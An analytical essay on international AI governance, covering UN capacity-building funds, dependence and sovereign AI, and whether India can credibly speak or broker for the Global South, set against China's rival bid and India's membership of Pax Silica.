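The panel's report still described the UN fund as a proposal in July 2026. On the day the panel published it, Guterres promised to set out proposals on capacity "soon", according to a United Nations transcript. An AI summit on Africa resolved in 2025 to create a $60 billion fund. The Secretary-General's report cautions that several recent announcements of funds name no clear source of finance, and that even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

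The closest working counterpart to Akbaruddin's fund is the AI 10 Billion Initiative of the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme. Implementation began in October 2026, starting with five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). A development bank backs the initiative, as he wanted, but it covers only Africa.

The UN has made more progress on institutions than on funding. On 5 July 2026 a network of capacity-building centres began work in Geneva, with members from 19 countries and organisations. Fudan University, whose centre is a member, reports that Chinese, Indian and Senegalese institutions led the preparations and that the organisers first met in person in Chennai. The members plan a shared curriculum and wider access to open compute and data. Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026)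 reports that a Chinese diplomat at the launch called for more concrete and sustainable cooperation on training and applications. India and China rarely build institutions together, so their joint role gives some support to Akbaruddin's hope that rivals can cooperate on practical matters.

New Delhi also produced the Global AI Impact Commons, meant to help countries copy applications that have worked elsewhere. A Carnegie Endowment podcast on the project covers what can keep a good product built in Bangalore from reaching the farmer or district hospital that could use it. Distance is the smaller obstacle, since a hospital in Malawi would also need the tool in Chichewa, a reliable connection and a doctor to see the patients it flags.

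India itself mainly offers training. Its Technical and Economic Cooperation programme, which dates from 1964, brings officials from other developing countries to India for short courses, some on AI. These courses are useful for a ministry that has to buy or regulate AI, but a few weeks isn't long enough to train a machine-learning engineer. At the summit, an Indian official also outlined Maitri, a proposed platform for shared access to AI resources. If it gave other countries access to India's public chips, it would be similar to Akbaruddin's cloud credits, with a government as the supplier.

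### Dependence and sovereign AI

Critics of this kind of help fear that it turns poor countries into permanent customers. McNeil (2026) makes this criticism of the UN itself in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*. According to Dunya News, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo told the Security Council that developing countries must not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere".

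Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from advocates of aid. The Secretary-General's report suggests that companies could supply services at cost or below market price in return for access to emerging markets and talent. Cloud credits fit that description. An agency that builds its records system around one provider's tools will find it expensive to leave, and the provider knows this when the free period ends. The panel concludes that countries relying on foreign models, cloud services and data pipelines may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards.

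Sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country controls itself, is the usual answer, but few countries can control every part of it. At several steps in making advanced chips, a single company holds 80% or more of the world market, so a national data centre still depends on foreign suppliers. Guven (2025), in *Becoming "Global AI garage" or "Digital colony?"*, thinks India's reliance on foreign hardware puts its AI ambitions at risk. India has far more money and engineers than most of the countries it would like to help.

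The opposing view is that poor countries do better by adapting existing models. The panel found in its November brief that modest-cost language models can work well when countries combine open models, rented compute and carefully prepared local data. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer cannot revoke access. However, the developer can keep its next version closed and cannot monitor misuse of the current one. Users can also remove the safeguards, which matters most in countries with little capacity to deal with the results.

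There is good evidence that narrow tools help. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and saved thousands from blindness. An existing care network made sure that patients received treatment afterwards. The result shows that a country can benefit from AI without owning a frontier model, though it doesn't show that an adapted language model would do as well in a classroom or a court. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* also reports documented benefits from task-specific tools in health and agriculture.

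The adapters have the better case on models but the weaker one on compute. Crane AI Labs, which works on African languages, trained a Luganda text-to-speech model on an Italian public supercomputer and found cloud credits good enough for experiments but not for building. Relying on public machines abroad is also a form of dependence, though using several suppliers reduces the power of each. In *South-South AI Collaboration*, Sharma and Munga (2026) see the high cost of entry as a reason for developing countries to cooperate with one another, and the panel thinks coalitions may have to pool compute, data and money to develop AI at all.

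Local-language datasets create the least dependence of anything Akbaruddin's fund would pay for, provided that the communities or countries concerned own them. Compute credits create the most, but they would be safer if recipients could spend them with any provider, including a public supercomputer or a neighbour's data centre, and if the fund paid only for work that recipients could move elsewhere.

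## India as a voice for the Global South

If India lent its public chips to other developing countries, it would become one of the suppliers they depend on while also offering to speak for them. Their governments would want to know how India would represent them. Vajiram & Ravi calls India a voice for the Global South almost in passing, but the phrase can describe three different roles.

A delegate speaks for others on their instructions. The Group of 77, the main caucus of developing countries at the UN, works this way. Its members, now more than 130, agree on a common position, and the country holding the chair that year reads it out. A country leads by example when it has done something others want to copy, and it needs nobody's permission. A broker carries proposals between parties that disagree. It doesn't need instructions either, but the parties have to believe it isn't secretly working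 for one of them.

Akbaruddin's article mostly presents India as a broker. According to Vajiram & Ravi's summary, India has credibility with several blocs and can act as a bridge between them. Vision IAS describes India as a mediator after the disagreements in Paris, and adds that the proposed code of conduct would borrow from several international frameworks. Akbaruddin's view that India should connect what already exists, rather than try to found a global AI authority, fits this role. Such an authority would need a treaty, a budget and inspectors. Akbaruddin presumably knows how hard these are to get, since he spent five years at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has all three.

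The passages on Aadhaar and UPI present India as an example, but little beyond the word "voice" presents it as a delegate for other countries. None of the summaries explains how other governments would instruct India or remove it from that role. If anything, Akbaruddin's proposals make a delegate less necessary, because a host that includes more developing countries in the discussions lets them speak for themselves.

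### How Akbaruddin sees India's hand

Akbaruddin has explained how he thinks influence works in multilateral bodies. Brookings' *India-China dynamics in multilateral and minilateral organizations* (2023) is the transcript of a podcast in which Tanvi Madan interviewed him and Indrani Bagchi, a former diplomatic editor of the Times of India. They don't discuss AI, so the interview is evidence of his views on diplomacy and China, and only indirectly of his views on AI.

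Akbaruddin thinks India has less bargaining power than China. When he first served in New York, China paid less than 2% of the UN's budget. By 2023 it paid 15%, while India's share had risen only from 0.6% or 0.7% to about 1%. China and Russia also deal with each other in the Security Council every day, so they can concede on one subject in exchange for gains on another. India has what he called "limited trading options". He wanted India to be nimble by investing in diplomats, since it wouldn't outspend China.

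One of Akbaruddin's examples is a dispute over data in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group led by China and Russia. He said India was uneasy with China's position that each country should have sole control over its data, but the other members accepted it, which left India alone. The same dispute could easily return in AI talks because developers want data from many countries, though he didn't draw that connection himself.

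He also described how China worked phrases such as "win-win" into UN resolutions. Other delegations took them for harmless good wishes, and even the United States needed two or three years to see that they came from Xi Jinping's official doctrine. Diplomats then had to remove them as each resolution came up for renewal. A small foreign ministry with one afternoon to read a draft on AI would have little chance of noticing similar phrases.

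Akbaruddin's comparison of two Chinese initiatives is the most useful part of the conversation for judging India's own plans. India joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and became its second-largest contributor. He approved because governments had negotiated the bank's treaty together and the bank follows rules. India stayed out of the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. He called it a hub with spokes, in which China decides what to fund and disputes go to courts in Shanghai. Other developing countries could apply the same test to an Indian AI platform, which would also be a hub if India alone decided who gets time on its chips, even on generous terms.

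Bagchi said that the Global South was "India's to define". Akbaruddin did not claim this, but he did describe a rival claim by China. He said that China lobbies against reform of the Security Council by warning that developing countries would gain little and that Africa would be left behind. China was thus speaking for developing countries to block a change that India wanted.

### His four grounds in 2026

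Akbaruddin relies first on India's standing with rival blocs, and India's access to them is easy to confirm. It is the only country in both BRICS, the group that Brazil, Russia, India and China founded, and the Quad, which links it with the United States, Japan and Australia. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists speeches by the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, to his BRICS counterparts on 14 May 2026 and to the Quad ministers on 26 May. In September he addressed meetings with Latin American, Caribbean and Pacific island ministers at the UN.

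The United States and China are both willing to meet India, but trust is harder to demonstrate. India's biggest concern at the UN is getting a permanent seat on the Security Council. Akbaruddin told Brookings that in more than thirty years he had never heard an American diplomat at the UN speak up for an Indian seat, though several presidents had endorsed one elsewhere. He said China had blocked every attempt at reform.

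Aadhaar and UPI make a better case for India as a voice for the Global South. The Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia have all used MOSIP, open-source identity software developed in Bangalore that drew on experience with Aadhaar. They chose it because it suited them, and India needed no formal leadership role for that to happen. It is less certain how much of this carries over to AI. The builders of an identity system know in advance what a correct match between a person and a record looks like, but there is no such simple standard for a model that advises farmers or summarises court files. The division of labour, in which the state builds a shared base and companies build services on it, is the part most likely to transfer.

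India's record at home also complicates the example. Vajiram & Ravi presents Aadhaar as proof that technology can serve everyone, but failed fingerprint checks have kept some poor Indians from their food rations. India also has no dedicated AI law yet for other countries to copy, only guidelines, though its government now accepts that it may need one. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) argues that such a law should borrow the European Union's risk-based design and hold the state to the same standard as business.

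The public consultation of June 2025 is at most another example to copy, since it gave India no mandate from other countries.

Hosting the New Delhi summit gave India temporary influence. The Carnegie Endowment credits the summit with prioritising questions that the earlier, safety-oriented meetings had not. Its seven working groups covered human capital, inclusion, trusted AI, resilience, science, the democratisation of AI resources, and social good. Switzerland will set the agenda in 2027, so India will have to persuade it like any other country.

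### What India asked for

India has continued to argue for inclusion since the summit. At the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, its junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, said that the Global South must first close its capacity gaps to participate meaningfully in AI governance, according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). Taken literally, "first" would mean that poor countries wait years to take part, whereas Akbaruddin wants them to participate while they build capacity. *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026) reports a milder version, in which developing countries need more support to take part. Singh also called the UN the right place to reach agreement, which fits Akbaruddin's advice against building a new authority.

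On 22 September Jaishankar chaired a meeting in New York of what India calls like-minded Global South countries and friends. He told the ministers that the Global South was in the "back row of decision-making", according to Prokerala's *EAM Jaishankar calls for strengthening Global South solidarity to face crises* (2026). AI was one of many topics, along with shipping, fertiliser and the right to industrialise. He wanted AI to stay human-centric and developing countries to share the tools they build themselves.

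This meeting is the closest thing India has to a constituency. Jaishankar urged joint solutions on subjects including technology at the previous year's gathering, according to Lokmat Times' *EAM Jaishankar proposes multi-pronged Global South strategy to tackle challenges* (2025), and the Maldives warmly endorsed him there. Khaleel (2025), in *High-Level Meeting of Like-Minded Global South Countries*, called India "aptly placed to lead such a dialogue" and thanked it for amplifying "our voice". That is real support from a small neighbour, but guests usually thank the host, and leading a dialogue is a smaller task than negotiating on someone's behalf. The meeting is also a poor test of how countries outside the group view India, because India convenes it.

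In the General Assembly four days after the 2026 meeting, Jaishankar defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models, in a passage that Jahangir and Hendrix quote. Hardly any government would object to that right. It is most useful to countries that can afford to build models, including India, and it places no obligations on the companies that already have them. Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) contrasts his emphasis on inclusion with other leaders' calls for stronger oversight of frontier AI. In November, however, India's ambassador to the UN, who holds Akbaruddin's old post, called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict, as Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026) reports.

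The best evidence for India as a broker comes from BRICS, which it chaired in 2026. The BRICS summit adopted its own New Delhi Declaration, separate from the one that closed the AI summit in February. By Jaishankar's account, in IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026), the BRICS declaration emphasises democratic access to AI resources, secure and trustworthy systems, investment in human capabilities, and AI for growth and social good. These themes closely match four of the February summit's seven working groups. India appears to have brought language from that summit, whose declaration the United States endorsed, into a group that includes China, Russia and Iran.

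That is a modest success at connecting frameworks, the task Akbaruddin set. But the description is Jaishankar's own, and general phrases are easy to adopt because they commit nobody to anything. A suspicious diplomat might even interpret India's favourite terms the way Akbaruddin interpreted "win-win".

### Pax Silica and the middle powers

During the February summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supply chains for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing. Fortune describes its purpose as countering Chinese AI efforts and names Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel among the existing members. Joining an alliance meant to keep China, a large developing country, at a disadvantage conflicts with the aim of including everyone at the summit India was hosting.

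An article in The Hindu in July 2026, almost a year after Akbaruddin's, made the case against India on this basis. According to a summary by the study site Ease My Prep, *India, AI governance, and a voice for the Global South* (2026), the article's author argued that the summit had drifted from solidarity towards raising capital for Indian AI and speeding up adoption at home. India increasingly presented itself as a "middle power", an influential state that ranks below the great powers, and had agreed, as part of Pax Silica, to a pro-innovation approach to regulation. The author concluded that this weakened India's claim to speak for the Global South.

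Nachiappan (2026), in *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit*, treats India's promotion of access and inclusion and its deepening supply-chain partnerships as parts of one strategy. That seems the more accurate description. India needs chips, and nearly everyone who makes the best ones is aligned with the United States. If India refused those chips out of solidarity, it would have less to share with other countries.

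Akbaruddin probably wouldn't be shocked by the talk of middle powers either. In 2023 he expected India to work more closely with countries such as Germany, Italy and Britain, and said it had already tilted towards middle powers that understood it "slightly better". The label doesn't have to exclude poorer countries. Jahangir and Hendrix record that India, Brazil, Kenya and Barbados signed a declaration on multilateralism and UN reform in September alongside Canada, Australia and the European Union.

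How much Pax Silica matters depends on the role India plays. As a delegate, India would have a serious conflict of interest, because it would belong to an alliance that most of the countries it represented had not joined. As an example, it would lose almost nothing. As a broker, it would lose some of Beijing's trust and gain some of Washington's, though the BRICS declaration seven months later suggests that China was still willing to agree on texts with India.

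India's regulatory promise may do more damage. The duties in Akbaruddin's frontier code would fall mostly on American developers, and the Trump administration would probably call them anti-innovation. India can still propose them, but its promise has given Washington an argument for telling it to stop.

### Different countries, different needs

Even if India had never joined Pax Silica, it would be hard to say what a single voice for the Global South should ask for. Tech Policy Press' *Rethinking Sovereign AI as Strategy* argues that control over compute is vital for some countries, while others would get more public value from adapting applications. It suggests that control over services is a reasonable middle ground for most. A fund has to divide its money among these priorities, and a negotiator has to decide which one to trade away.

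Some interests within the Global South conflict. Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports that Malaysia's foreign minister told the General Assembly that the Global South cannot become "a destination for data centres while decisions about AI are made elsewhere", and that he wanted the burden on water, energy and land taken seriously. India competes for the same data centres. If Malaysia charged investors the full cost of their water, some of them might build in India. South Africa wants more of its minerals processed at home, while a country trying to make chips wants a cheap and steady supply of them. One spokesman also can't satisfy both Türkiye and Argentina, which disagree about whether to regulate AI at all.

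It is especially difficult for India to claim to speak for Africa. The continent has its own body, the African Union, which adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. South Africa asked in September for Africa to have a stake in the rules, a request to be heard directly. India has also engaged with Africa irregularly. Akbaruddin steered the third India-Africa Forum Summit in 2015, and India unveiled the theme and logo of the fourth only in April 2026. China has held its equivalent forum every three years since 2000.

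China is India's strongest overall rival for this role. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building that more than 140 countries co-sponsored. On 26 July 2025, five days after Akbaruddin's article appeared, Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and offered to host it in Shanghai. The proposal resembled the kind of new global body that Akbaruddin thought India should not try to create. Chinese companies also publish capable open-weight models, while India mainly offers courses and experience.

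China's bid also has weaknesses. Many governments worry about depending on China, as they do about depending on the United States. Akbaruddin argued in 2023 that small countries resent pressure and retaliate in secret ballots, and noted that the number of international organisations with a Chinese head had fallen to one. India will face a secret ballot too. In July 2026 it launched its campaign for a Security Council seat in 2028 and 2029, so it needs the votes of the countries it says it speaks for. A good result would show that these countries like India, but not that they want it to negotiate their AI policy.

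### Trust on one issue at a time

The best reply to these objections is that a broker doesn't need a general mandate. Norway hosted secret talks between Israel and the Palestinians in 1993 without representing either. Both sides had to trust it with that negotiation, but they didn't have to agree with its other policies. India could likewise help with a particular AI problem even if Malaysia competes with it for data centres and China dislikes India's partners.

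Testing models in more languages is a good candidate. India faces the problem on a large scale, most developing countries share it, and no government loses when a model becomes safer in Hausa or Nepali. Training is another, since Indian and Chinese institutions have already helped set up a network of capacity-building centres together. Reporting AI accidents might also work, provided India reported its own.

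India is less suited to negotiations over chips, where it has joined one side, or over the duties of frontier developers, because it has promised to regulate lightly. Singapore and Barbados have already taken up parts of the safety agenda without claiming to speak for the Global South. Different countries could broker different agreements, with India leading where it shares its partners' interests.

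This reply does narrow Akbaruddin's claim considerably. Governments trust India most easily on subjects where they have little to lose, and the decisions that most affect who holds power over AI, such as who may buy advanced chips and what developers must disclose, are mostly not among them. His account of how China and Russia bargain offers a partial answer. A country that is useful on many small issues collects favours that it can use on a larger one. India had too few in 2023, and agreements on languages, training and accident reports would be a practical way to gain more.
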